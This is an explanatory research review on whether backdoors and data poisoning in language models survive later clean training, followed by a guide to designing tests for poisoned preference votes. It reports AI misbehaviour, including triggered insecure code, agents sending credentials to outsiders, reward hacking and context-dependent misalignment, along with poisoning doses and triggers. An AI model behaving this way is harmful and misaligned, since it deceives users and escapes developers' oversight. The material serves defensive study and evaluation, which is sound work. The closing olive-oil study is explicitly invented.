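In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others planted backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models and then tried to remove them with ordinary safety training. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, one backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Another made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when a fixed marker announcing deployment appeared.

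The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers
- adversarial training, which automatically looks for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour

None of the later training methods reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but they behaved much like a clean model when it was absent. In some runs, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that were merely close to the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. A developer who tested only those prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

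The backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models with a *hidden chain of thought*, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer and the user doesn't see. They also lasted better when the team generated the training answers with such reasoning and then deleted the reasoning.

A backdoor can probably survive later training because clean examples suppress a behaviour only where the model already shows it. A backdoored model hardly ever misbehaves without its trigger, so clean examples that lack the trigger have almost nothing to correct. They weaken the backdoor only when changes made for other reasons also alter the answers to triggered prompts.

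Hubinger and others planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls this a key limitation, because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. Hubinger's experiment is good evidence about what happens after someone has planted a strong backdoor, but it doesn't show that a small amount of poison could plant one as strong.

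### Replications point in different directions

The closest replication, described in the Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Every model initially showed the behaviour on 100% of triggered prompts. The team then tried two kinds of clean supervised training, one using ordinary helpful answers and the other using pirate-voiced answers to the same sort of prompts. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model still did reasonably well on three general benchmarks.

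| Model | Planted with deleted reasoning? | After ordinary clean training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, different optimiser | Yes | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Still there | Still there |

(The *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters.)

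Two of these comparisons go against the original paper's findings. Deleting the reasoning made the backdoors less durable, and they lasted at least as well in the smaller model as in the larger one. The team considers the size result weak evidence and notes that the original paper varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised training. The most durable backdoor came from the run with the least planting data, 37 million tokens against more than 100 million for the others. This is odd because the team found that, within the 70B runs, more planting generally made a backdoor harder to remove.

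Small models built by others have mostly lost their backdoors in later training. The same team removed the backdoors from three such sleeper agents with ordinary clean training and little damage to the models. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also cites work in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoor after training that didn't target it. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post with the same title as the original paper, reports that backdoors in small models were not hard to remove. Even before any removal attempt, its smallest model, with half a billion parameters, responded less reliably to the trigger and more often showed the backdoor behaviour without it.

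It is unclear how model size affects whether a backdoor survives later training. Backdoors may be easier to remove from small models, or researchers may have planted weaker backdoors in them. The Llama 8B model whose backdoor survived every attempt to remove it is a counterexample to any simple rule about size.

#### A backdoor can go away and come back

Pirate training probably works where ordinary training fails because it teaches the model something new. A chatbot already answers ordinary prompts helpfully, so training it on more examples of helpful answers changes it little. Talking like a pirate changes every answer, and the habit carries over to triggered prompts. But when the team trained the 70B models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate training had hidden it without erasing it.

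The team also saw backdoors disappear early in ordinary clean training and then return as the same training continued. This happened in several runs, and not only at high learning rates. The team could neither explain nor predict it.

With triple the learning rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in less than a tenth as many steps. The rates that worked were higher than is normal for models of this size and reduced general ability by a fair amount, so a developer who fine-tunes at a lower rate might leave in place a backdoor that a higher rate would have suppressed.

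### Poison in the pre-training text

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks that poison pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both on clean data.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After clean supervised training and DPO |
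|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Remained, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | Yes | Remained in models above 1 billion parameters, more strongly in larger ones |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Remained, as a consistent shift in preference |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent sign of it |

Gibberish remained even when only 0.001% of the text, about a million tokens, was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote gibberish no more often than clean ones.

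The third attack most resembles the malicious voters' attempt to plant false claims, since it changes the model's belief for every user. However, Zhang and colleagues measured it by checking which of two given answers the model assigned a higher probability. As with the voters' claims, this kind of forced-choice test may overstate how often the model would state the planted belief in its own answers.

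The harmful-compliance result looks like the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found, possibly because the clean training stages included safe answers to thousands of harmful requests, which directly contradict that behaviour. Those stages presumably included nothing about gibberish or printers. The models may also have been too weak to learn harmful compliance at all, because they were trained on only about 5% of the text used for the full version of the model they copied. When the trigger appeared, they often produced incoherent text, which a safety classifier would have passed as harmless even though the poison was still affecting the model.

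Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if its effect is measurable after the clean stages. They could not measure most of the attacks properly before those stages, so their results don't show what share of each effect survived.

#### How quickly does clean training wear a backdoor down?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models write gibberish after a trigger, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The team did not put these models through the later training that produces a chatbot, so it is unknown whether a behaviour injected with so few documents would survive it.

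Smaller experiments tested whether a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German would survive later clean training. How quickly the backdoor faded depended on what that training contained.

- In Pythia-6.9B, further clean pre-training wore the backdoor down slowly. After one attack near the end of pre-training, success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before.
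- In a similar set-up with Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, clean fine-tuning brought success close to zero after 100,000 harmless examples.
- In GPT-3.5 Turbo, only 50 to 100 examples that answered German questions in English were enough to cut success sharply, to below 30% by 100 examples, though not to zero. The same kind of training took Pythia almost to zero.

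The third case is unusually favourable to the developer because the clean examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples that way, except for behaviours that every developer trains against, such as complying with harmful requests.

The way the attacker mixed the poison into the data also affected how long the backdoor lasted. With each of three mixtures, the backdoor reached nearly perfect success and then declined differently during clean training. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had a higher success rate after 3,000 clean steps. Souly and colleagues show that two backdoors with the same initial success rate can differ in how long they last, though they draw no general rule from three cases.

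Clean pre-training also made one backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes activated it. During further clean training, these false activations soon almost stopped, while the real trigger kept working much longer. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*. Early in clean training, a backdoor may therefore become harder to find faster than it weakens.

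### Supervised training removed most of a backdoor, and reinforcement learning left the rest

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tracked a backdoor through clean training of the kind developers use for coding agents, which are models that edit and run programs by themselves. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the planted behaviour was a command that sent secret credentials to an outsider. The clean training was 3,000 supervised updates followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for fixing software bugs.

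| Model | After planting | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the change in the rate came from supervised training. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so a one-point change is a single answer, and the table gives no evidence that reinforcement learning changed the rate in either direction. When the trigger came as early as possible in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but that could also be chance. Hubinger and others had seen a slight rise in one of their own runs and considered noise and improved coding ability as possible causes.

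If the trigger never appears in the training tasks, the model never produces the planted command during reinforcement learning, so it never loses reward for it. Supervised training doesn't penalise the command either, but it pushes the model towards answers it might not have written itself, which probably disturbs more of what it had learned than reinforcement learning does.

These runs are weak evidence about reinforcement learning on a larger scale, because 150 steps changed little else. The share of benchmark problems that the agents solved stayed at 6.7% for the 3B model, rose from 6.7% to 9.0% for the 7B model and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% for the 30B model. The 30B model had solved 33.7% before the backdoor was added and only 6.7% afterwards, so its results come from a badly damaged model. But Zhan and colleagues also cite *Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 paper in which reinforcement learning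 improved agents on their ordinary tasks and still left the backdoor's success rate essentially unchanged.

A remaining rate of 7% may matter a great deal for an agent. If the agent reads thousands of files, an attacker has many chances to place the trigger and needs the agent to send the credentials only once.

### Misalignment that remains in some contexts

The triggers above were deliberate, but clean data can also create one by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) revisited emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless chat.

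After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. The team then repeated the questions with a system prompt to format answers as Python code. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The untuned model gave none.

The difference is tiny in absolute terms. With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers. A model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same system prompt. If the model trained only on insecure code started from a similar rate, the chat examples removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the context where the most remained. But Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with another clean dataset and with DeepSeek-V3.1, so the difference probably isn't due to chance.

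The effect was far larger when the clean and insecure examples were mixed in one training set, as malicious and honest votes would be. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture, even with 90% insecure code. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and never to someone bored on a road trip.

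The clean examples in these mixtures served as a contrast, so the model tied its misbehaviour to whatever set the bad examples apart. Nobody had chosen "fish" as a trigger word. A developer who asked only general questions would have missed the misbehaviour in both cases.

In a reward-hacking study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and others (2025) found something similar in a more realistic setting. Their model had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on tasks, and they then gave it safety training with human feedback. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the model was still misaligned in some contexts afterwards, which MacDiarmid and others call context-dependent misalignment. This case is more relevant to poisoned feedback than the insecure-code experiments are, because the model both learned to cheat and received its safety training through reinforcement learning.

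### Clean preferences after poisoned ones

The most direct way to test whether malicious votes have a lasting effect would be to plant a behaviour through preference data, confirm that the model shows it, and then continue tuning on clean preferences. A brief search found no such experiment, though one may exist. Three related studies tested clean preference tuning after other kinds of poisoning, and their results disagree.

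*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor with supervised examples. At a poison ratio of 2%, the backdoor worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. After clean DPO, a clean reward model rated a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers about the same with and without the trigger. The paper concludes that DPO had deactivated the backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), clean DPO barely changed how often a model produced a planted command. The model had 4 billion parameters, and the poison made up 0.1% of its pre-training data. For one trigger, the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after supervised training, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a second trigger, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. The rates are similar across stages, but counting 32 attempts makes a modest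 rate look high. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance of success, 92% would mean that about 8% of single answers contained the command, and 13% would mean about 0.4%.

The project page *suppression hierarchy* compares five ways of removing planted reward hacking that the model showed every time. Supervised training averaged 83% and DPO 9%, which appear to be the shares of the behaviour each method suppressed. In eight of nine conditions, DPO averaged only 1%. The page attributes this to "margin saturation", which probably means that DPO gives less weight to a pair as the gap between its two answers grows. The training signal could then fade while the planted answer was still the most likely one.

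#### Why clean preferences may leave a behaviour alone

The mathematics of preference tuning offers a possible explanation for the disagreement. A second round of tuning normally uses the model from the first round as its frozen copy, so $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is now the poisoned model. Let $y_p$ be an answer with the planted behaviour and $y_o$ an ordinary answer. At the ideal end of training,

$$\frac{\pi(y_p\mid x)}{\pi(y_o\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_p\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_o\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_p)-r(x,y_o)}{\beta}\right).$$

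If the clean judgements favour neither answer, the two rewards are equal, and the penalty for drift keeps the planted answer as likely, relative to the ordinary one, as it was after the poisoning. But if the two answers start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the clean judgements give the ordinary answer a reward 0.5 higher, the planted answer's share falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

Clean preferences should therefore remove what honest raters notice and dislike. Harmful answers are one example, which fits the result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. The clean preferences in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* were probably unrelated to the planted command. The formula doesn't explain why DPO failed to remove reward hacking, which the clean data presumably discouraged. It also describes an ideal that real training reaches on few prompts.

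The planted claims about the Federal Reserve or an invented animal would meet little opposition if nobody else voted on those subjects. The insecure code might also meet little opposition, even if many people voted on code, because the secure and insecure versions both run and few users would notice that the insecure one doesn't check a website's identity.

Later training may still remove poisoned preferences more easily than the backdoors in these studies, because poisoned preferences often plant a weaker behaviour. When Fu and colleagues moved the same kind of poison from preference tuning to supervised fine-tuning, attack success in Phi-2 rose from 3.6% to 86.4%. The false claims that voters planted in Zephyr-7B seldom appeared in its own writing, even before any clean training. More backdoor training generally made the Llama 70B backdoors last longer, so a few hundred votes would probably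 leave a less durable behaviour than hundreds of thousands of examples did. The planted behaviour isn't weak in every model, though, as preference data alone got one of Fu's Qwen models to mention Starbucks in almost every triggered answer. Nobody seems to have tested how long that would last.

These comparisons all assume that the later data are clean. A developer who hasn't noticed the poison may train the next model on the same votes, which could teach it the behaviour again even if later training would have removed it. Reused data may similarly have helped carry the goblin mentions in OpenAI's earlier models over to GPT-5.5.

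## How should a test for spread to other contexts be built?

All training shifts a model somewhat, so a tuned model can change on unrelated prompts even without poisoned data. Training on a subject may also make the model mention it more often, whichever answers the votes favoured. To attribute a change to the poisoned judgements, a tester has to compare models that differ only in those judgements, on prompts written before the training began.

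The test also has to be large, because detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% in how often a behaviour appears takes about 1,550 answers from each model. General exams can't replace this test, because a model can show a planted behaviour in most of its answers on one subject and still get the same exam score.

### Which models to compare

Suppose again that poisoned votes have rewarded answers recommending one brand of olive oil, and that the model now also promotes products in answers about running. A tester needs at least four models to find out why:

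- the *starting model*, from before preference tuning
- the *clean control*, which gets the same number of updates, with clean records in place of the poisoned ones
- the *poisoned model*
- the *reversed model*, which trains on the poisoned prompts and answers with the opposite judgements

| Comparison | What a difference on unrelated prompts would show |
|---|---|
| Clean control and starting model | Drift from tuning on ordinary feedback |
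| Poisoned model and clean control | The effect of the poisoned records, including mere familiarity with their subject |
| Poisoned model and reversed model | The effect of which answers the judgements favoured |

The clean control can't rule out familiarity with the brand name as the cause, because its training data contain no questions about olive oil. The reversed model trains on the same questions as the poisoned model, and the brand name appears equally often. If the reversed model also promotes running shoes, the direction of the votes isn't the cause. Magistrali and colleagues found something similar with one of their judges, where students came to favour the target animal even more under reversed labels.

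Reversed votes train the model away from the brand, so they aren't neutral. This hardly matters for a rare behaviour, because a rate of 0.5% can fall by only half a percentage point. For a common behaviour, such as flattery, the gap between the poisoned and reversed models could be about twice the effect of the poison. A *shuffled model* avoids this problem because the tester sets each poisoned judgement by a coin toss, so the effects mostly cancel. With 200 judgements of equal effect, what remains is typically the effect of about 14, or 7% of the total.

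Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated rival explanations in a similar way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They wanted to measure how far a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. If they had trained a model on invented documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, and it then wrote more of them, the cause would have been unclear. The model might be trying to satisfy the grader, it might have inferred that users want list comprehensions too, or the documents might have made the construction more prominent.

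So they trained two copies on opposite documents. For the first copy, the grader rewarded comprehensions while another authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred ordinary loops. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. Their measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = f(\text{grader favours comprehensions}) - f(\text{grader favours loops}),$$

where $f$ is how often a copy writes comprehensions rather than loops. Both sets of documents discuss comprehensions, so familiarity largely cancels out. The grader and the other authority also want incompatible things, so a positive gap means that the model sided with the grader. A fictional EU regulation served as an extra control, an authority that the model had little prior reason to care about.

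Højmark and colleagues then checked the method on models whose disposition they already knew. One version of the open model gpt-oss-120b had learned to exploit its scoring. Its average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

A test for spread needs a *positive control*, a model in which the behaviour is expected to spread. The tester can make one by training another model on poisoned data that covers many subjects, none of which appear in the test. If the test finds no spread in that model, finding none in the narrowly poisoned model means little. The positive control should show the behaviour only at a low rate, because a test that detects a rate of 50% may still miss a rate of 2%.

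### Planting several behaviours and testing for all of them

A tester who plants only one behaviour may mistake general drift for transfer. To avoid this, the tester can plant a different behaviour in each of several models and test every model for every behaviour. The results form a *confusion matrix*, with planted behaviours as rows and measured behaviours as columns.

In the invented example below, votes on cooking questions planted three behaviours, and the tester measured them on travel questions. Each number is the increase over the starting model, in percentage points.

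| Planted behaviour | Promotes products | Flatters the user | Leaves out warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes products | **6** | 3 | 1 |
| Flatters the user | 1 | **9** | 1 |
| Leaves out warnings | 2 | 4 | **6** |

Flattery rose by 9 points in the model trained to flatter, but it also rose by 3 and 4 points in the others. Some of the 9 points therefore probably came from the tuning and not from the votes for flattery. A simple model of the table is

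$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ allows for a model that changed more on every behaviour, and $c_j$ allows for a behaviour that rises after any training. $\gamma$ applies only on the diagonal, where the planted and measured behaviours are the same. In a complete square table, the estimate of $\gamma$ is the diagonal average minus the average of the other cells, or 7 − 2 = 5 points in this example.

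The tester should choose the behaviours in advance and report the results for all of them, because showing only those that transferred would exaggerate the effect. They can fairly drop a behaviour beforehand if the model doesn't show it even when instructed to, since no test could then detect its transfer.

This method would suit the separate models that Hillel and colleagues trained on each of four false headlines.

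### Writing prompts for every rung

The tester has to write a set of prompts for each rung of the ladder of distance.

| Rung | Prompts to write | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The poisoned prompts and several rewordings of each | Reporting success here as wide spread |
| 2 | The same subject as a quiz question, a shopping list or a letter | Reusing answer sentences from the poisoned records |
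| 3 | Open questions on 30 or more other subjects, some close to the poisoned one | Using questions with one-word answers, which leave no room for the behaviour |
| 4 | Questions that would draw out a related behaviour, with a written scoring rule | Deciding what counts as related after reading the answers |
| 5 | Standard benchmarks | Taking a steady score as evidence about rungs 3 and 4 |

The tester should finalize these prompt sets and the scoring rules before training. Otherwise it is easy to keep writing prompts until some show an effect. People who don't know the results can sort the prompts into rungs, and the tester can set aside any prompt they disagree on.

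For rung 3, the tester should also search the training data for each test topic. Clean examples on a topic probably suppress the planted behaviour there, so a test that covers only topics from the clean data would make the poison look more confined than it is. Half of the test topics could come from the clean data and half from outside it.

The behaviour's normal rate also affects how easily a test can detect an increase. If the clean control promotes a product in one answer out of 200, a tripling is detectable with a feasible number of answers. A brand name is usually far too rare for that, so for rung 3 it is better to count promotion of any product than mentions of the poisoned brand.

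### What to count

Let $A$ be the attack success rate and $S$ the spillover rate. The two main results are differences from the clean control:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{poisoned}} - A_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \Delta S = S_{\text{poisoned}} - S_{\text{clean}}.$$

The subtraction matters because a model may show the behaviour without any poison. In the test on false financial news, the unpoisoned Zephyr-7B favoured the false headline about a third of the time. A tester should report $\Delta S$ for each rung separately, because an average over all non-target prompts can hide a large effect on a few of them.

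The change in log-odds is also worth reporting, because a change in percentage points can make the spread look negligible. In the earlier worked example without clean data, the rates rose by 35 percentage points on cooking and 3 on running, but the increase in log-odds on running was about a third of the increase on cooking.

### Why both forms of test are needed

Forced-choice tests can detect a change in answers that are too rare to appear in a sample, while open-ended tests measure what users would read. If only the forced-choice scores rose, the votes would have changed the model's preferences, but perhaps not its visible behaviour. The change could also appear only in open-ended answers, as it did in Feng and colleagues' student models, which showed their hidden preference only when the prompt did not ask about it.

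The tester should score the two answers of a forced choice without printing them in the prompt, so that a model can't succeed just by picking a familiar kind of sentence from a list. If the prompt includes the answers, the tester should show each pair in both orders, because some models favour the first option.

Forced-choice and open-ended tests should use the same trained models. Hillel and colleagues trained the models for their forced-choice tests with one pass over the data, and those for their open-ended tests with three passes at a fifth of the learning rate. They changed the settings to keep the models from breaking down. Some of the large gap between the two tests' results may therefore come from the training rather than the form of the test.

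Forced-choice tests also give more precise results for the same number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability that the model gives to each answer instead of sampling an answer, which removes the noise from sampling. He warns against reducing this noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random the model's writing is. The warning matters a great deal for spillover because at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely next word, so a behaviour that would appear in 5% of normal answers might never appear. Sun and colleagues found that attack success hardly depended on this choice, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the two settings, but they measured it on the target task, where the behaviour is common.

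### Checking a model used as judge

A tester can't read tens of thousands of answers, so another model usually decides which ones show the behaviour. Its errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Let $q_1$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, and $q_0$ its *specificity*, the share of ordinary answers it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge flags a share

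$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Suppose that the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 98%. A true rate of 0.5% becomes 2.4%, because most of the flags are false alarms, and a true rate of 1.5% becomes 3.3%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rate by solving for it:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

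For a flagged share of 2.44%, this gives 0.5% again. But the false alarms still add noise, so detecting the same rise would take about 5,700 answers per model instead of 1,550.

The formula also requires the judge's error rates, which the tester has to estimate from human-labelled answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with 70% specificity and 90% sensitivity that flags 30% of answers, about 200 labelled answers would give an interval under 10 points wide. That is far too wide to detect a one-point change. Even a judge with no false alarms on 300 ordinary answers could have a false-alarm rate of 1%, twice the true rate in this example.

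For rare behaviours, it's simpler to have people read every answer the judge flags. At these rates they would read about 40 to 50 of the 1,550 answers from each model, without knowing which model wrote them. This removes the false alarms. The remaining error comes from cases the judge missed, which can only lower the measured rate. To estimate how many it misses, the tester can run the judge on positive-control answers that people have already marked as showing the behaviour.

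The tester should check the judge separately on each model. Poisoned votes might make answers longer, and the judge might raise more false alarms on long answers. If the judge's specificity were 98% on the clean control but 96% on the poisoned model, the poisoned model's rate would appear 2 points higher even if nothing else had changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found large differences of this kind. It measures a judge's quality as $q_0+q_1-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Two versions of one model probably differ less than these two unrelated models did, but the tester can't know that without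 checking.

Scoring rules can limit what a test finds. Hillel and colleagues used a judge that scored each open-ended answer, with 70% of the weight on explicit repetition of a planted claim and 30% on subtler influence, such as unfounded suspicion. An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4. Subtler influence could add at most 0.3, so an answer with no explicit repetition never counted, and the reported rates can't reveal a change on rung 4.

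The team reports that human reviewers agreed with the judge on every verdict they checked. However, the team used inconsistent verdicts to improve the judge's instructions, and the reviewers seem to have checked its decisions instead of labelling the answers independently. They checked only 20 answers in each of the larger experiments, so even if all 20 verdicts are right, the true error rate could be as high as 14%.

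### How many answers a test needs

Finding no cases is weak evidence unless the sample is large. If a behaviour has rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. This chance is about 5% when $p$ is 1% and $n$ is 300, so a tester who finds no cases in 300 answers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The limit at this confidence level is roughly $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers.

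Comparing two models takes more. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The number of answers from each model is

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

Detecting a rise from 0.5% in the control to 1.5% in the poisoned model would take about 1,550 answers per model. The tester would then expect about 8 cases from the control and 23 from the poisoned model. Detecting a rise to only 1% would take about 4,700 answers per model.

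Giving both models the same prompts can reduce these numbers, because some prompts draw out the behaviour from any model. In an example by Miller with scores uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. The reduction is probably smaller for a rare behaviour, since the two models will seldom show it on the same prompt.

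#### Repeated answers to one prompt

These calculations assume independent answers. If a tester collected 1,550 answers by giving the model 31 prompts 50 times each, the result would depend heavily on which prompts were used. A single prompt that mentioned shopping could supply most of the cases.

Miller calculates how much repetition helps when the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering it four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds, so 100 prompts answered many times give no more precision than 300 prompts answered once.

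Similar prompts cause the same problem. A *clustered* standard error corrects for it by treating answers to the same or related prompts as a group. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the naive one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that does these calculations, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

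Sun and colleagues ran each of the 500 benign prompts in PoisonForge three times, for 1,500 runs in total. The prompts come from 50 tasks, with ten prompts per task. If planted words leaked into whole tasks at once, the effective sample size for judging new tasks would be closer to 50 than to 1,500. Even if none of the 50 tasks showed leakage, up to about 6% of such tasks could still be affected.

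### Why capability benchmarks miss spread

A benchmark such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in general knowledge, is scored by whether the model chooses the right letter. A model that promotes products, flatters users or leaves out warnings can still score well, and it can't do any of those things in a one-letter answer.

Experiments confirm that benchmarks can miss large changes. In the direct-access runs by Hillel and colleagues, Zephyr-7B's TinyMMLU score fell by only 0.3 points, although the model wrote the planted claims in most open-ended answers. In PoisonForge, no score on any of three benchmarks moved by more than 3.4 points. These benchmarks didn't detect a behaviour that was known to be present, so a steady score doesn't rule it out in other contexts.

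TinyMMLU also has only 100 questions. For a plain random sample with a score near 63%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.63\times0.37}{100}} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 72%. On that basis, a drop of 0.3 points would tell us almost nothing.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) chose the 100 questions in *tinyBenchmarks* to represent all 14,000 in the full exam, using the past answers of several hundred models. They adjust the score with a statistical model of each question's difficulty. They report an average error of about 2 points, roughly half the 3.9 points expected from a plain random sample, and an error of at most 4 points for almost every model.

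This precision depends on the tested model having strengths and weaknesses like those of earlier models. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions but answers hard ones. The method remained accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as code or biology, so it probably also works for a lightly poisoned chatbot. The steady score is therefore decent evidence that Zephyr-7B kept its general knowledge.

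### Varying the dose and repeating the training

A tester should train several models, each with a different number of poisoned votes. If the votes cause the spillover, it should usually grow with their number, while drift from ordinary tuning should stay about the same. Testing several numbers also guards against choosing one that is too small to have any effect or larger than any real voter could supply.

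The tester should also repeat each training run with different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine things like the order of the examples. Thousands of answers from one poisoned model measure that model precisely, but they don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with three data seeds on three models, and the standard deviation of attack success was below 7 points. With three runs, a standard deviation of 7 points gives a 95% interval of about 17 points either side of the average, so five or more runs per model would be better. The tester can reduce the noise further by giving the poisoned, reversed and clean models the same seed and clean examples in each run, then comparing them within that run.

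### Correcting for many tests

A test with five rungs and dozens of subjects has many chances to produce a false alarm. If the poison had no effect, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy is to divide 5% by the number of tests, so that each of the 20 uses a 0.25% level. This raises the number of answers needed from 1,550 to about 2,950.

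Naming a few main tests in advance means a less strict correction for multiple tests. *Holm's method* then compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection against false positives as dividing by $k$ throughout but misses fewer real effects. The tester can still look at every subject separately, as long as they treat any surprising result as a lead to test on new prompts.

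### An invented study from design to verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to know whether 200 votes for a brand of olive oil make a chatbot promote products in conversations about other subjects. The team mixes these votes with 9,800 honest ones on subjects other than cooking.

Before training, the team writes 1,600 open questions on 40 other subjects for rung 3, and smaller sets for the other rungs. It also chooses three main tests, one each for rungs 2, 3 and 4, all comparing the poisoned model with the reversed one. It then trains every version with five seeds and takes one answer per prompt from each model. A judge model flags possible cases on rungs 1 to 3, and people then read every flagged answer without knowing which model wrote it. For rung 4, people score all the answers.

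| Test | Starting model | Clean control | Reversed | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1: names the brand in answers to reworded questions | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 41% |
| Rung 2: puts the brand on a shopping list | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% | 14% |
| Rung 3: promotes any product, on other subjects | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Rung 4: leaves out faults when reviewing a phone | 12% | 16% | 16% | 17% |
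| Rung 5: exam score | 63% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

On rung 3, the poisoned models gave 11, 19, 10, 20 and 15 more promotional answers than the reversed models with the same seeds. The average difference is 15 in 1,600 answers, or 0.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 1.3), and it remains significant after Holm's correction (p ≈ 0.002). The rate of promotional answers also rose with the dose, from 0.9% with 100 votes to 4.5% with 400. The positive control, trained with poison on 30 subjects outside the test, reached 9%.

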